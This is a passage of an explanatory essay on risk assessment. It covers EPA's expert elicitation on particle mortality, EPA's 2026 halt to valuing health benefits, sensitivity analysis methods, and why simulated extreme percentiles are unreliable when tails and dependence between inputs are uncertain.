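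Morgan, one of the six peer reviewers, had urged EPA to have the study published in a journal. Roman, Walker and colleagues published it in 2008 as *Expert judgment assessment of the mortality impact of changes*, with Industrial Economics and EPA staff among the authors. EPA included the elicitation in its June 2010 *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold*. Only Expert K had built a threshold into his answer, and he gave it a 50% chance of existing.

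Later research has supported the majority on the basic association. Colonna, Koutrakis and colleagues (2022) write in *Mortality Attributable to Long-Term Exposure to Ambient Fine Particulate Matter* that studies of this kind have consistently linked long-term exposure to deaths, but warn that applying the results to poorly studied places may involve considerable uncertainty. Their co-authors include Cooke and two people who had worked on the elicitation, one as an interviewer and one as a peer reviewer.

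The study did not lead to binding rules. A panel of EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed the agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), but the paper presents only the task force's opinions and does not commit the agency to anything. An analyst who submits a distribution based on judgment must still follow the 1997 documents, which require disclosing the use of judgment but offer little guidance on how to question an expert.

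### When not to ask experts

Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the necessary science. EPA's study took two years and included a day-long interview with each expert, but it organised what the experts already knew and produced no new data on particles or deaths. Warner North, another peer reviewer, similarly said that the field needed more research and discussion before agencies applied such results widely.

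Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, adds a more basic test: whether the topic has experts whose knowledge gives them a basis for predictions, since some topics do not. The elicitation on fine particles passes fairly easily, because the 12 experts could cite large studies of real deaths, argue about specific flaws in them and say whether each flaw would raise or lower the estimate. It is much less clear that elicitations about AI catastrophe pass.

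The test is hard to apply because people who know a great deal about a subject may still be poor at predicting it, and a panel will produce neat percentiles whether or not its members predict well. Test questions can help, but only where the subject has outcomes that experts can predict and analysts can check.

### EPA stops valuing the benefits

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January, when EPA released its economic analysis of a new rule for combustion turbines. The rule weakened pollution limits for fossil-fuel turbines at power plants, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

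EPA gave uncertainty as its reason. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) quotes the agency saying its past practices often gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions have fallen so much. According to Newsday, EPA also said it had published specific estimates without ranges or other qualifications. A spokesperson told Axios that the agency still considers and values the effects on health.

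The National Research Council made much the same complaint about single numbers in 1994, but it recommended publishing the uncertainty. EPA has now dropped the estimate instead, although it had 12 full distributions for the most important input as early as 2006. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that the analysis will now quantify companies' costs but not the benefits. EPA will still report changes in emissions, but the Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* says these show almost nothing about health by themselves, because someone has to link them to what people breathe and how it affects them.

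The elicitation partly supports EPA's point about cleaner air. Expert L was 99% sure particles cause deaths at concentrations above 10 µg/m³ but only 75% sure below that, and Expert K thought a threshold might lie below 10. Still, eight of the 12 experts used the same slope down to 4 µg/m³, and L and B kept the same medians in cleaner air. These answers justify a wider range at low concentrations, but no expert's best estimate there was zero.

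Whether the uncertainty matters also depends on the rule. Under President Biden, EPA estimated that its proposed fine-particle rule could bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every $1 spent, according to Newsday. Dividing that by 14, the ratio between E's and K's expected effects, leaves about $5.50. This check is rough, because $77 was the high end of the estimate and the value placed on a life is also uncertain. But it suggests that the 2006 experts' estimates could have supported the same decision despite their disagreement. For a rule whose benefits were only twice its costs, the choice of expert could have changed whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

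EPA says it will resume valuing the benefits when updated models meet "rigorous" standards. In its analysis of the turbine rule, it says it will wait until it is "confident enough in the modeling". An analyst cannot tell from either phrase, or from the 1997 policy's call for "adequate supporting data", how much uncertainty the agency would accept.

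## Which inputs drive the result?

Collecting data and interviewing experts are expensive, so an analyst needs to know which inputs are worth the effort. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result depends on each input or assumption. EPA requires analysts to report the results of a sensitivity analysis (Condition 3 of its 1997 policy) but lets them choose the method. EPA explains several methods in an appendix to its 2001 guidance and tries them on an invented workplace where people swallow a chemical in tap water and soil.

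The example concerns harm other than cancer, so the result is a hazard index, meaning the daily dose divided by a reference dose considered safe. The level of concern is 1. The equation is:

**Hazard index = [(Cw × Iw × AFw) + (Cs × Is × AFs)] × EF × ED / (BW × AT × RfD)**

C is the concentration of the chemical, I is the amount of water (w) or soil (s) a worker swallows, AF is the fraction of the chemical the body absorbs, and RfD is the reference dose. The other terms are the same as in the earlier well example, except that the averaging time AT covers only the years in the job.

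### Pathway shares and sensitivity ratios

The quickest check is to divide each pathway's contribution by the total. For a highly exposed worker, water contributes 1.02 to the hazard index and soil 0.15, so water's share is 87%. For an average worker, it is 94%. (The input list gives a soil concentration of 90 mg/kg, but the results match 200 mg/kg.) An analyst might therefore spend most of the available time on the water data. But a pathway with a small average share can still matter a lot to some workers, and only a simulation will show this.

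To compare individual inputs, analysts often use the sensitivity ratio, which economists call elasticity:

**Sensitivity ratio = percentage change in the result / percentage change in the input**

In most exposure equations this ratio is useless for ranking inputs. Suppose the risk is X × K, where K stands for everything else in the equation. If the analyst raises X by a fraction *d*, the risk becomes X(1 + *d*) × K. It has risen by the same fraction, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is 1 for every input in the numerator, whether that input hardly varies or varies a thousandfold.

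An input in the denominator, such as body weight, has a ratio of −1/(1 + *d*), which depends only on *d*, the fractional change the analyst chose to test. The ratio is −0.95 for a 5% increase and −0.67 for a 50% increase.

The ratio is not much more useful when pathways are added together. Water intake and absorption from water both have a ratio of 0.87, and the two soil inputs both have 0.13, which are the pathways' shares of the total. The number of days worked per year multiplies both pathways, so it has a ratio of 1 and ranks first. But it accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the simulation, because that number is similar for most of these workers. EPA concludes that the ratio is best for finding dominant pathways. It can also help with more complex equations. For example, if the risk depends on the square of an input, the ratio is about 2.

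An analyst could arguably satisfy Condition 3 with a table of sensitivity ratios that are all equal to 1.

### Allowing for how much each input varies

The sensitivity score fixes the main problem by multiplying the ratio by the input's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. Analysts who know the input's range but not its standard deviation can use the range divided by the mean instead.

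A simple case shows why the spread matters. Suppose the risk is the product of three independent lognormal inputs, A, B and C, with log-standard deviations of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. All three have a sensitivity ratio of 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent quantities add up:

**0.3² + 0.6² + 1.0² = 0.09 + 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.45**

A therefore accounts for about 6% of the variance in the logarithm of risk, B for about 25% and C for about 69%. The 95th percentile of risk is 7.2 times the median. That ratio would fall only to 6.8 if everyone had the median value of A, but to 3.0 if everyone had the median value of C.

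### Correlation and regression

After a simulation, the analyst has thousands of draws, each with a value for every input and for the result. The Pearson correlation measures how closely an input *x* and the result *y* follow a straight line:

**r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]**

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages, and *r*² is the fraction of the result's variance explained by a straight line fitted to the draws.

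The Spearman rank correlation uses each value's position in order of size instead of the value itself. If *d* is the difference between the two ranks in a draw and *n* is the number of draws, then:

**r = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]**

The table compares the methods on the workplace example, for which EPA ran 5,000 draws. It corrects two small arithmetic errors, one in the ratio for body weight and one in the score for soil intake.

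| Input | Ratio | Coefficient of variation | Score | Squared Pearson correlation | Squared rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water intake | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 41% | 36% |
| Fraction absorbed from water | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 34% | 44% |
| Body weight | −0.95 | 0.16 | −0.15 | 5% | 5% |
| Days worked per year | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3% | 3% |
| Fraction absorbed from soil | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1% | 2% |
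| Soil intake | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.08 | under 1% | 1% |
| Years in the job | 0 | 2.21 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The scores give nearly the same ranking as the simulation, so an analyst who knows roughly how much each input varies may not need a simulation to rank them. Years in the job has by far the widest spread but no effect on the result, because it appears in both the numerator and the averaging time and cancels out.

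The most influential input is water intake under the Pearson correlation, but the fraction absorbed under the rank correlation. Water intake is lognormal, so a few workers drink a great deal, and the Pearson correlation gives those extreme values full weight. Using ranks reduces their influence. The fraction absorbed has no such extremes because it can't exceed 1.

Multiple regression fits a single equation that includes all the inputs, Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + error. To compare coefficients measured in different units, the analyst multiplies each one by its input's standard deviation and divides by the standard deviation of the result. The analyst can also drop one input and see how much less of the result's variance the regression explains. Either way, the analyst should check R², the share of the variance that the whole regression explains. If R² is low, the model is probably not close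 to linear and the ranking may be wrong.

Correlation can also miss a strong relationship completely. If the result is the square of an input distributed symmetrically around zero, the input determines the result exactly, but their correlation is zero. A scatter plot would show the curve.

As in the wildlife refuge example, these rankings leave out inputs the simulation held fixed, here including both concentrations. EPA warns that the concentrations may still contribute greatly to the uncertainty. In a separate two-dimensional example, uncertainty about the average soil concentration accounted for more than half of the uncertainty in the 95th percentile of risk. With 25 soil samples, the upper end of the 90% range for that percentile was 22 in a million. Doubling the number of samples lowered it to 9.5 in a million, assuming the new samples had the same average and spread as the old ones.

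### What drives the highest risks?

An input such as how much water people drink can matter little across the whole population but a great deal among the people at highest risk. Suppose 20% of residents drink from a contaminated well, and the rest drink town water with a tenth as much of the chemical. Everyone drinks between 0.8 and 1.2 litres a day, with all amounts equally likely. The risk is 0.8 to 1.2 in a million for people on town water and 8 to 12 in a million for well users.

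The source of the water accounts for about 98% of the variance in risk, and intake accounts for about 2%, even including its combined effect with the source. But the 10% of residents at highest risk are all well users who drink more than a litre a day. The source doesn't vary within this group, so intake accounts for all the differences in risk among them.

Intake explains which well users have the highest risk, but they wouldn't be in the top 10% without the well, so this result doesn't mean that the manager should tell people to drink less. An analyst can investigate what puts people in the top group by comparing their inputs with everyone else's, a technique called Monte Carlo filtering. Here, 100% of the top group use the well, compared with 11% of the other residents.

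EPA describes both approaches for the range above the 90th percentile, and says the ranking of inputs is especially likely to change there when inputs are highly skewed. The ranking did not change in the workplace example. With 5,000 draws, a statistical test comparing the groups can find even trivial differences significant, as a test of fit can on a large sample, so the analyst should also look at the size of the difference.

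### Interactions and Sobol indices

The squared Pearson correlations in the workplace example add up to 85%. The other 15% comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, an extra litre of water does more harm to someone who absorbs most of the chemical than to someone who absorbs little of it.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure interactions without assuming that the model is linear. Each input X has two of them:

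- **First-order index** = V[E(Y | X)] / V(Y). Fix X at one value, average the result over all the other inputs, and repeat for other values of X. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance, and it gives the share that X explains alone.
- **Total index** = E[V(Y | all inputs except X)] / V(Y). Fix every input except X, and calculate the variance that remains. Its average over all the other inputs' values, divided by the total variance, gives the share that involves X, including its interactions.

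The standard formulas assume that the inputs are independent. For the three-input example, they give:

| Input | Share of variance of log risk | First-order index for risk | Total index for risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6% | 3% | 11% |
| B | 25% | 13% | 39% |
| C | 69% | 53% | 83% |
| Sum | 100% | 69% | 133% |

The logarithm of risk is a sum, so it has no interactions, whereas risk is a product, and interactions account for about 31% of its variance. The total indices add up to more than 100% because they count each interaction once for every input involved.

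The ranking is the same in every column here, but the choice between risk and its logarithm can matter. About 60% of the variance of risk comes from the top 1% of draws, so the indices for risk mostly describe rare, extreme cases. Another method measures how far the whole distribution of results shifts when one input is fixed. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) consider such measures better suited to skewed results, though harder to interpret.

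Interactions matter most when harm requires several things to go wrong. Suppose a plant has two independent safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and an accident happens only if both fail. Each safeguard has a first-order index of 9% and a total index of 91%. Knowing whether one safeguard has failed usually tells you little about whether there will be an accident, because about 82% of the variance comes from the interaction between the two.

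### Is changing one input at a time enough?

The most common kind of sensitivity analysis changes one input and keeps all the others at their baseline values. The sensitivity ratio is an example. If both of the plant's safeguards work in the baseline, making either one fail causes no accident, so an analyst using this method would conclude that neither safeguard matters.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues argue in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019) that changing one input at a time leaves most combinations of inputs unexplored. Their geometric argument comes from *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010). With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube with the baseline at its centre. Changing one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the sphere that just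 touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube.

With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the equivalent cube. The tests cover even less than that, because they follow only a few lines through the sphere. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the figure "a very generous upper bound".

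Saltelli and colleagues also surveyed 280 of the most-cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 2012 to 2017, across 19 subject areas. Of these, 41% used a global method, which varies the inputs together or repeats the tests from many starting points. Another 34% changed one input at a time, and 25% either used an unclear method or had no sensitivity analysis. At least 61% of the models were nonlinear. Pharmacology and toxicology had the lowest share of papers using global methods, at about 10%.

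Their overall failure rate is uncertain. They give 42% in the abstract, but the conclusion gives a range from just over 20% to 65%, depending partly on how many of the unclear models were linear. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) reported Saltelli's estimate that 96% of analyses were wrong. The gap is too large to be explained by progress, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on how people count. The 34% is the firmest of them, though in some of those papers the model may have been simple enough for the method to work.

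Changing one input at a time has some advantages. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out that a model is less likely to crash when only one input moves away from a baseline that works, and that any change in the result must come from that input. The analyst also doesn't need to specify distributions for the inputs, as Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) note in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, though they consider such local methods to be of more limited use.

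Doing without distributions is an advantage when nobody has a basis for choosing them. In *Comment on "Deterministic Sensitivity Analysis Under Ignorance"*, Vreman, Geenen and colleagues (2021) report a critic's argument in health economics that probabilistic sensitivity analysis is not rational under complete ignorance. This is an argument against assigning probabilities, but it doesn't require varying inputs one at a time. An analyst can test combinations of extreme values without saying how likely they are, and for the plant with two safeguards this would reveal the accident.

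The geometric argument is also weaker than it seems, because an unexplored region matters only if the model does something there that the analyst couldn't have predicted. Saltelli and colleagues accept that one-at-a-time tests are adequate for linear models, and a product becomes linear once the analyst takes logarithms. For a single-pathway exposure equation, the analyst can therefore work out which inputs drive the result from the spread of each input and a little algebra. The criticism is much stronger for models with thresholds or steps that depend on each other, because nobody can predict their behaviour just by looking at them.

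Global methods are still rare in at least one field. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on real options, a way of valuing the freedom to delay or change an investment. Of these, 66% changed one input at a time, 22% changed two, and only four papers used a global method. Two-thirds of the papers tested two to five inputs. The review included only papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, so practice across the whole field may be worse.

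The 2001 Superfund guidance does well by this standard. It uses a worked example to show the weakness of the sensitivity ratio, and the correlation and regression methods it recommends after a simulation count as global. Those methods need no extra model runs, because the analyst already has the draws. Yet Saltelli and colleagues often found that analysts in medicine and economics had run a full Monte Carlo simulation and then ranked the inputs by changing one at a time.

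### Values, distributions and equations

With every method so far, an analyst can answer only questions about the model they built. They might change three separate things: an input's value, its distribution, or the equation itself.

Changing an input's value shows how much the result changes in response. In the three-input example, raising any one of A, B or C by 10% raises the risk by 10%.

Changing an input's distribution shows how much the result depends on the spread or shape the analyst assumed. Suppose an analyst gives C a log-standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1.0. The result's 95th percentile falls from 7.2 times the median to 4.0 times. C's share of the log variance falls from 69% to 36%, making B the largest contributor at 51%. If an overconfident expert supplied the distribution for C, the analyst might collect more data on the wrong input.

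Changing the equation can have a much larger effect than either. In the plant with two safeguards, the chance of an accident is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Raising both failure rates to 12% increases it only to 1.4%. But if one failure is enough to cause an accident, the chance at the original failure rates is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

Only this last kind of test can show that the equation is wrong. When analysts vary values or distributions, the computer solves the same equation every time, so anything the equation omits is missing from every draw. In the earlier well example, water intake accounts for roughly 85% of the variance of log risk and body weight for the rest. Those shares add up to 100% whether or not residents also inhale the chemical in the shower. To find out whether the omission matters, the analyst has to add shower inhalation to the equation and see how much the result changes.

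Sensitivity analysis can still expose a conceptual mistake or a bug if an input that should be irrelevant has a strong effect. Saltelli and colleagues say that global analyses usually turn up errors of some kind. But the analyst recognises such a mistake by comparing the result with outside knowledge, which may not exist for a poorly understood risk. Saltelli and colleagues also quote Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis, who write that if the model is wrong, measuring its sensitivity to a parameter is "a meaningless pursuit".

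EPA generally defines sensitivity as the response to changes in a model's inputs, but adds that "in a broader sense" it can include changes to the model itself. An analyst who read Condition 3 in the narrow sense could report accurate Sobol indices without ever testing a second equation, though Principle 1 calls for other plausible models. Testing a second equation shows only how much the answer depends on the choice of equation. Deciding which equation is wrong requires observations of the real system. Equations that share an omission may agree closely and still all be wrong.

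## How far can the extreme percentiles be trusted?

A simulated 99.9th percentile can be wrong even if it passes EPA's stability check (Condition 6). More draws reduce sampling error, the random error from using a limited number of draws, but they don't correct mistakes about the tails of the inputs or how the inputs move together.

### How many draws are enough?

Suppose a fraction *p* of the population is above some level of risk, and the analyst estimates *p* from *n* independent draws. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is:

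**Standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]**

With 10,000 draws, about ten should land above the 99.9th percentile, give or take three, so the estimated probability of exceeding that level is typically off by about a third. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100,000 draws.

The error in the percentile itself also depends on how thinly the results are spread in that part of the distribution:

**Standard error of a percentile ≈ √[q(1 − q) / n] / f**

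Here *q* is the percentile written as a fraction, such as 0.999, and *f* is the height of the density curve at that percentile. Far out in the tail, *f* is tiny, so the error is large.

For example, if a model multiplies four independent lognormal inputs, each with a log-standard deviation of 1, the variances of the logarithms add up to 4, so the result is lognormal with a log-standard deviation of 2. Its 95th percentile is about 27 times the median, and its 99.9th is about 480 times.

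| Percentile | Draws above it in a run of 10,000 | Standard error with 10,000 draws | Draws needed for a 5% standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95th | 500 | 4% | 7,000 |
| 99th | 100 | 7% | 22,000 |
| 99.9th | 10 | 19% | 140,000 |

This distribution is very wide. In the earlier well example, where the standard deviation of log risk is about 0.6, 10,000 draws estimate the 99.9th percentile with a standard error of about 6%.

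An analyst who doesn't know *f* can use the stored draws instead. In a run of 10,000 draws, the true 99.9th percentile lies between the 17th and 4th highest results about 96% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the four-input model, that range is typically about 350 to 820 times the median.

EPA says in its Superfund guidance that results are generally more stable in the middle of the distribution than in the tails. This is true of the median but not always of the mean. In the four-input model, the highest 2% of draws account for half of the mean, so with 10,000 draws the mean's standard error is 7%, larger than that of the 95th percentile.

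An analyst can measure sampling error without a formula by repeating the simulation with different random numbers. After ten runs, the standard deviation of the ten estimates shows roughly how far any one of them is likely to be off. In Principle 9, EPA asks for runs that use non-overlapping stretches of the random number sequence, because runs that share random numbers agree more closely than independent runs would.

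Recorded seeds let a reviewer reproduce a run exactly. Using the same seed for two versions of a model also removes most of the random noise from a comparison between them. But a reviewer can't tell from a recorded seed whether the analyst reported a typical run. With a standard error of 19%, an analyst who reported the lowest of 20 runs would understate the 99.9th percentile by about 30%, and a reviewer would notice only by trying new seeds.

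Analysts can also reduce the error with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into slices of equal probability and draws once from each. This guarantees that every input's tail appears in the run. It helps less with results that depend on several inputs being high at once. The formulas above also no longer apply, so repeated runs become more useful.

According to EPA, most one-dimensional models could run 10,000 draws in under a minute even in 2001, but two-dimensional analyses are harder. EPA's soil example simulated 2,000 people in each inner loop, so only about two fall above the 99.9th percentile. Sampling noise would then widen the uncertainty band, and a reader could mistake the extra width for a lack of knowledge about the site.

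### The tails of the inputs

Many distributions can fit the same data closely in the middle but differ in the tail. Haas (1997), in *Importance of Distributional Form in Characterizing Inputs to Monte Carlo Risk Assessments*, compared the upper tails of the lognormal, Weibull, gamma and inverse Gaussian distributions. The tails differed more when the standard deviation was above the mean than when it was below. For these wider distributions, an analyst needs more than 200 measurements to tell the four families apart reliably.

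The table below shows how large the gap can be for two of these families, the lognormal and the Weibull. In each row, the two curves have the same median and 95th percentile.

| Log-standard deviation of the lognormal | Its standard deviation divided by its mean | 99.9th percentile / median, lognormal | 99.9th percentile / median, Weibull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 22 | 13 |
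| 2 | 7.3 | 480 | 175 |

Even a sample of 200 measurements has only an 18% chance of including a value above the true 99.9th percentile. The analyst therefore uses the middle of the data to choose a curve, then trusts it in a region where there are usually no data. The wildlife refuge example had only 15 soil samples and 20 survey answers.

Haan, Storm and colleagues tested different input distributions in AGNPS, a hydrologic model, and concluded that good estimates of the means and variances matter more than the form of the distribution. Matching the mean and variance does remove much of the difference at the extreme percentiles. If a lognormal input and a gamma input have the same mean, and both have a standard deviation twice that mean, their 99.9th percentiles differ by only about 30%. But the variance of a skewed quantity depends heavily on its rare high values, so an analyst with few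 data doesn't have a good estimate of the variance either.

### Inputs that move together

The four-input model assumed independence. If the inputs are linked, high values tend to coincide and the tail grows. For *k* lognormal inputs that all have log-standard deviation σ, and a correlation of ρ between the logarithms of each pair, the formula is:

**Variance of the logarithm of the product = kσ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]**

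With four inputs and σ = 1, the variance rises from 4 if the inputs are independent to 16 if they are perfectly correlated. The figures in the table hold if the logarithms follow a joint normal distribution, the usual choice in simulation software.

| Correlation between each pair | 95th percentile / median | 99.9th percentile / median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27 | 480 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 18,000 |
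| 1 | 720 | 230,000 |

The median is the same in every row, so checking typical results would not reveal the effect of correlation. A correlation of 0.2, which many analysts would call weak, multiplies the 99.9th percentile by five, while the sampling error with 10,000 draws was 19%. Making a million draws would reduce the sampling error but not the larger error from ignoring correlation.

### When is it safe to ignore a correlation?

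Ignoring correlations often causes much smaller errors in real exposure models than in this example. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, looked for rules about when analysts could safely leave correlations out. They derived expressions for normal and lognormal inputs with linear correlations from standard error-propagation formulas. The formula above, which is of the same kind, shows that the effect depends on the spread of the inputs as well as on ρ. For two inputs with a log-standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.2, ignoring the correlation understates the 95th percentile by about 10% and the 99.9th by about 19%.

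In *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) added, multiplied and divided two inputs, using every pairing of normal, lognormal, uniform and triangular distributions. Correlation had a relatively small effect overall, while the choice of distribution could have a large one. They concluded that this choice probably matters more than whether the analyst includes correlations.

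Their result is good evidence about models in which one pair of inputs matters. It is harder to apply to models with more inputs, because two inputs form one pair, four form six, and ten form 45. When the model multiplies its inputs, each positively correlated pair adds to the variance of the product.

EPA gives an example with two varying inputs, the size of a fish meal and the number of meals a year. It ran 5,000 draws at each of three rank correlations:

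| Rank correlation | Median intake (µg a day) | 95th percentile | 97.5th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.50 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 9.0 |

(The inputs EPA lists imply lower intakes than these, but nearly the same ratios between the percentiles.) At the middle correlation, 2.5% of anglers exceed the advisory limit of 7.0 µg a day, and EPA warns that uncertainty about the correlation could affect the decision. But EPA also cites a survey of 250 anglers on the Savannah River, which found a rank correlation of 0.17 between the two inputs, measured by Kendall's tau. That corresponds to about 0.25 on the measure used in the table, and would raise the 95th percentile by about 15% and the 99.9th by about 30% compared with independence. Errors of that size seldom matter unless the estimate is already close to the limit.

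Ignoring a correlation can also overstate the risk. In the well example, the dose is water intake divided by body weight. If heavier people drink more, with a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of intake and weight, the 95th percentile is about 17% lower than under independence. EPA's guidance gets the direction wrong in one example, where it warns that neglecting the correlation between a diving duck's body weight and food intake may understate the tails. When the dose is food intake divided by body weight, neglecting the correlation overstates the upper tail, because the simulation pairs low weights with high intakes too often.

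When a decision depends on something like the 95th percentile, an analyst can therefore reasonably ignore a correlation that is weak or that involves an input with little influence on the result. Ignoring such a correlation is much harder to justify if the model multiplies many inputs with wide distributions, or if the decision depends on the 99.9th percentile.

### What a correlation coefficient leaves open

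Even a perfectly measured correlation doesn't determine how often extreme values of the inputs coincide. That depends on the copula, which describes how often each combination of the inputs' percentile ranks occurs. A typical water intake, for example, has a rank of 50%, and a very high one 99%. The copula contains all the information about how the inputs are linked and none about their individual distributions. A correlation coefficient summarises the copula in one number, and many different copulas give the same number.

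Under the normal copula, which goes with the joint normal distribution above, if two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 and one is above its 99.9th percentile, the other has only about a 5% chance of being above its own 99.9th. Other copulas with the same correlation produce joint extremes far more often. Clemen and Reilly (1999) showed how analysts can use copulas in risk models, and tested how sensitive a simple example was to the correlations they had assessed. Such a test is useful, but if the analyst changes only the correlation and keeps the normal copula, it doesn't cover the uncertainty about which copula to use.

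A small example in Ferson's *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (1996) shows how much such a test can miss. It multiplies two lognormal inputs, one with a median of 2 and a standard deviation 10% of its mean, the other with a median of 5 and a standard deviation 20% of its mean. If the inputs are independent, their product exceeds 14 with a probability of 6.5%. If nobody knows how they are linked, the probability could be anything from zero to 25%.

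The probability of exceeding 14 is greatest when very high values of one input occur with moderately high values of the other, so that as many products as possible just pass the threshold. Perfect correlation gives only 13% because it pairs the highest values with each other, which produces some products far above 14 and leaves fewer high values for the rest. An analyst who followed Principle 14 by trying every correlation from −1 to +1 would therefore report a range from about zero to 13%, barely half of the true range.

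The same thing happens with four inputs. In the table, the 95th percentile is 720 times the median under perfect correlation, but under the worst possible arrangement it is about 3,800 times the median. At the 99.9th percentile, the worst case is about 700,000 times the median.

Ferson assumes that probabilities in risk analysis are frequencies. A Bayesian could instead assume independence as a judgment and report 6.5%. That figure would depend on a judgment that nobody has checked against data, and under Principle 6 the analyst should tell the reader.

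Recent work in finance and insurance suggests that adding some information about dependence may not help in the far tail. In *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk*, De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026) study what they call hidden dependence, where one copula describes the inputs correctly except during a rare event, when all of them take their highest values at once.

Suppose the four lognormal inputs are independent 99.8% of the time. In the remaining 0.2%, all four are in their top 0.2% and move together perfectly. By De Vecchi and colleagues' formula, the rank correlation between any two inputs is 1 − 0.998³, or about 0.006. Distinguishing that from zero would take more than 100,000 paired measurements. Yet the 99.9th percentile of the product is 230,000 times the median, compared with 480 times if the inputs were always independent. An analyst with 100 paired measurements would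 have an 82% chance of seeing no case in which the inputs move together.

De Vecchi and colleagues prove a general version of this. An analyst may know each input's distribution and also know that the joint distribution is close to some reference model. However close it is, at high enough percentiles knowing that it is close does not lower the worst case. In a portfolio of loans with known default probabilities, a small departure from the normal copula can make the worst-case loss at a high percentile as large as the whole portfolio.

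They anticipate the objection that such extreme links are unrealistic, and answer that analysts without data on the tail should leave many possibilities open, and that extreme losses do sometimes occur together. This is convincing for loans, because a recession can make many borrowers default at once, but less so for water intake and body weight, because it is hard to think of an event that would push both to their extremes. The theorem shows which links the data cannot rule out, but an analyst needs to know something about the mechanism to say whether such a link is plausible.

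Data on dependence are scarce elsewhere too. *Portfolio Diversification and Concentration under Dependence Uncertainty* (2026) notes that estimates are often inaccurate as a result, even when the individual distributions are fairly well known. Analysts can respond by calculating the worst case, as they do with probability boxes. According to *The upper copula capacity* (2026), this is difficult in general, and most results are for weighted sums. Analysts can still apply those results to many exposure equations by taking logarithms.

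Analysts can narrow the bounds if they know something about the mechanism. *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments* (2026) does this for treatment effects by assuming that the treatment never lowers anyone's outcome, which rules out many possible links between outcomes with and without treatment.

### Six events that must all happen

Dependence matters just as much when a model multiplies the probabilities of separate events. Suppose a disaster requires six events, each with a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, the chance that all six happen is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

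If the analyst knows only the six separate probabilities, the answer could be anywhere between the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give them for any number of events:

**max[0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)] ≤ P(all happen) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)**

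For these six events, the lower bound is zero, because 3 − 5 is negative, and the upper bound is 50%. The probability is zero if, for instance, two of the events exclude each other, and 50% if one cause produces all six. More data on how often each event happens would not narrow this range.

Knowing the direction of the links helps somewhat. If the analyst is confident that the events can only make each other more likely, the lower bound rises to 1.6%, but the upper bound is still 50%. Ferson and colleagues suggest that positive links may be a reasonable assumption for machine parts that share a manufacturer or a repair history. They add that failures with a common cause often dominate random hardware failures in engineering practice.

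Even a weak common cause can make it much more likely that all six events happen. Suppose each event has a 70% chance when some background condition is favourable and a 30% chance when it is unfavourable, and the events are otherwise independent. If the condition is favourable half the time, each event still has an overall probability of 50%, and the correlation between any two is only 0.16. But the chance that all six happen is 5.9%, almost four times what it would be if the events were fully independent. If the two chances are 90% and 10% instead, the chance that all six happen is 27%.

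Checking the correlation between each pair of events isn't enough either. All six events could happen in one-eighth of cases, exactly three in half of cases, and exactly two in the rest, with the three or two chosen at random. Each event would then have a probability of 50% and every pair a correlation of zero, but the chance that all six happen would be 12.5%, eight times what it would be if the events were independent.

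An analyst also has to define correlation between events. In one of Ferson and colleagues' examples, two events have probabilities of 29% and 22%. If they are independent, the chance that both happen is 6.4%. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 10.1% under one definition and 7.0% under another.

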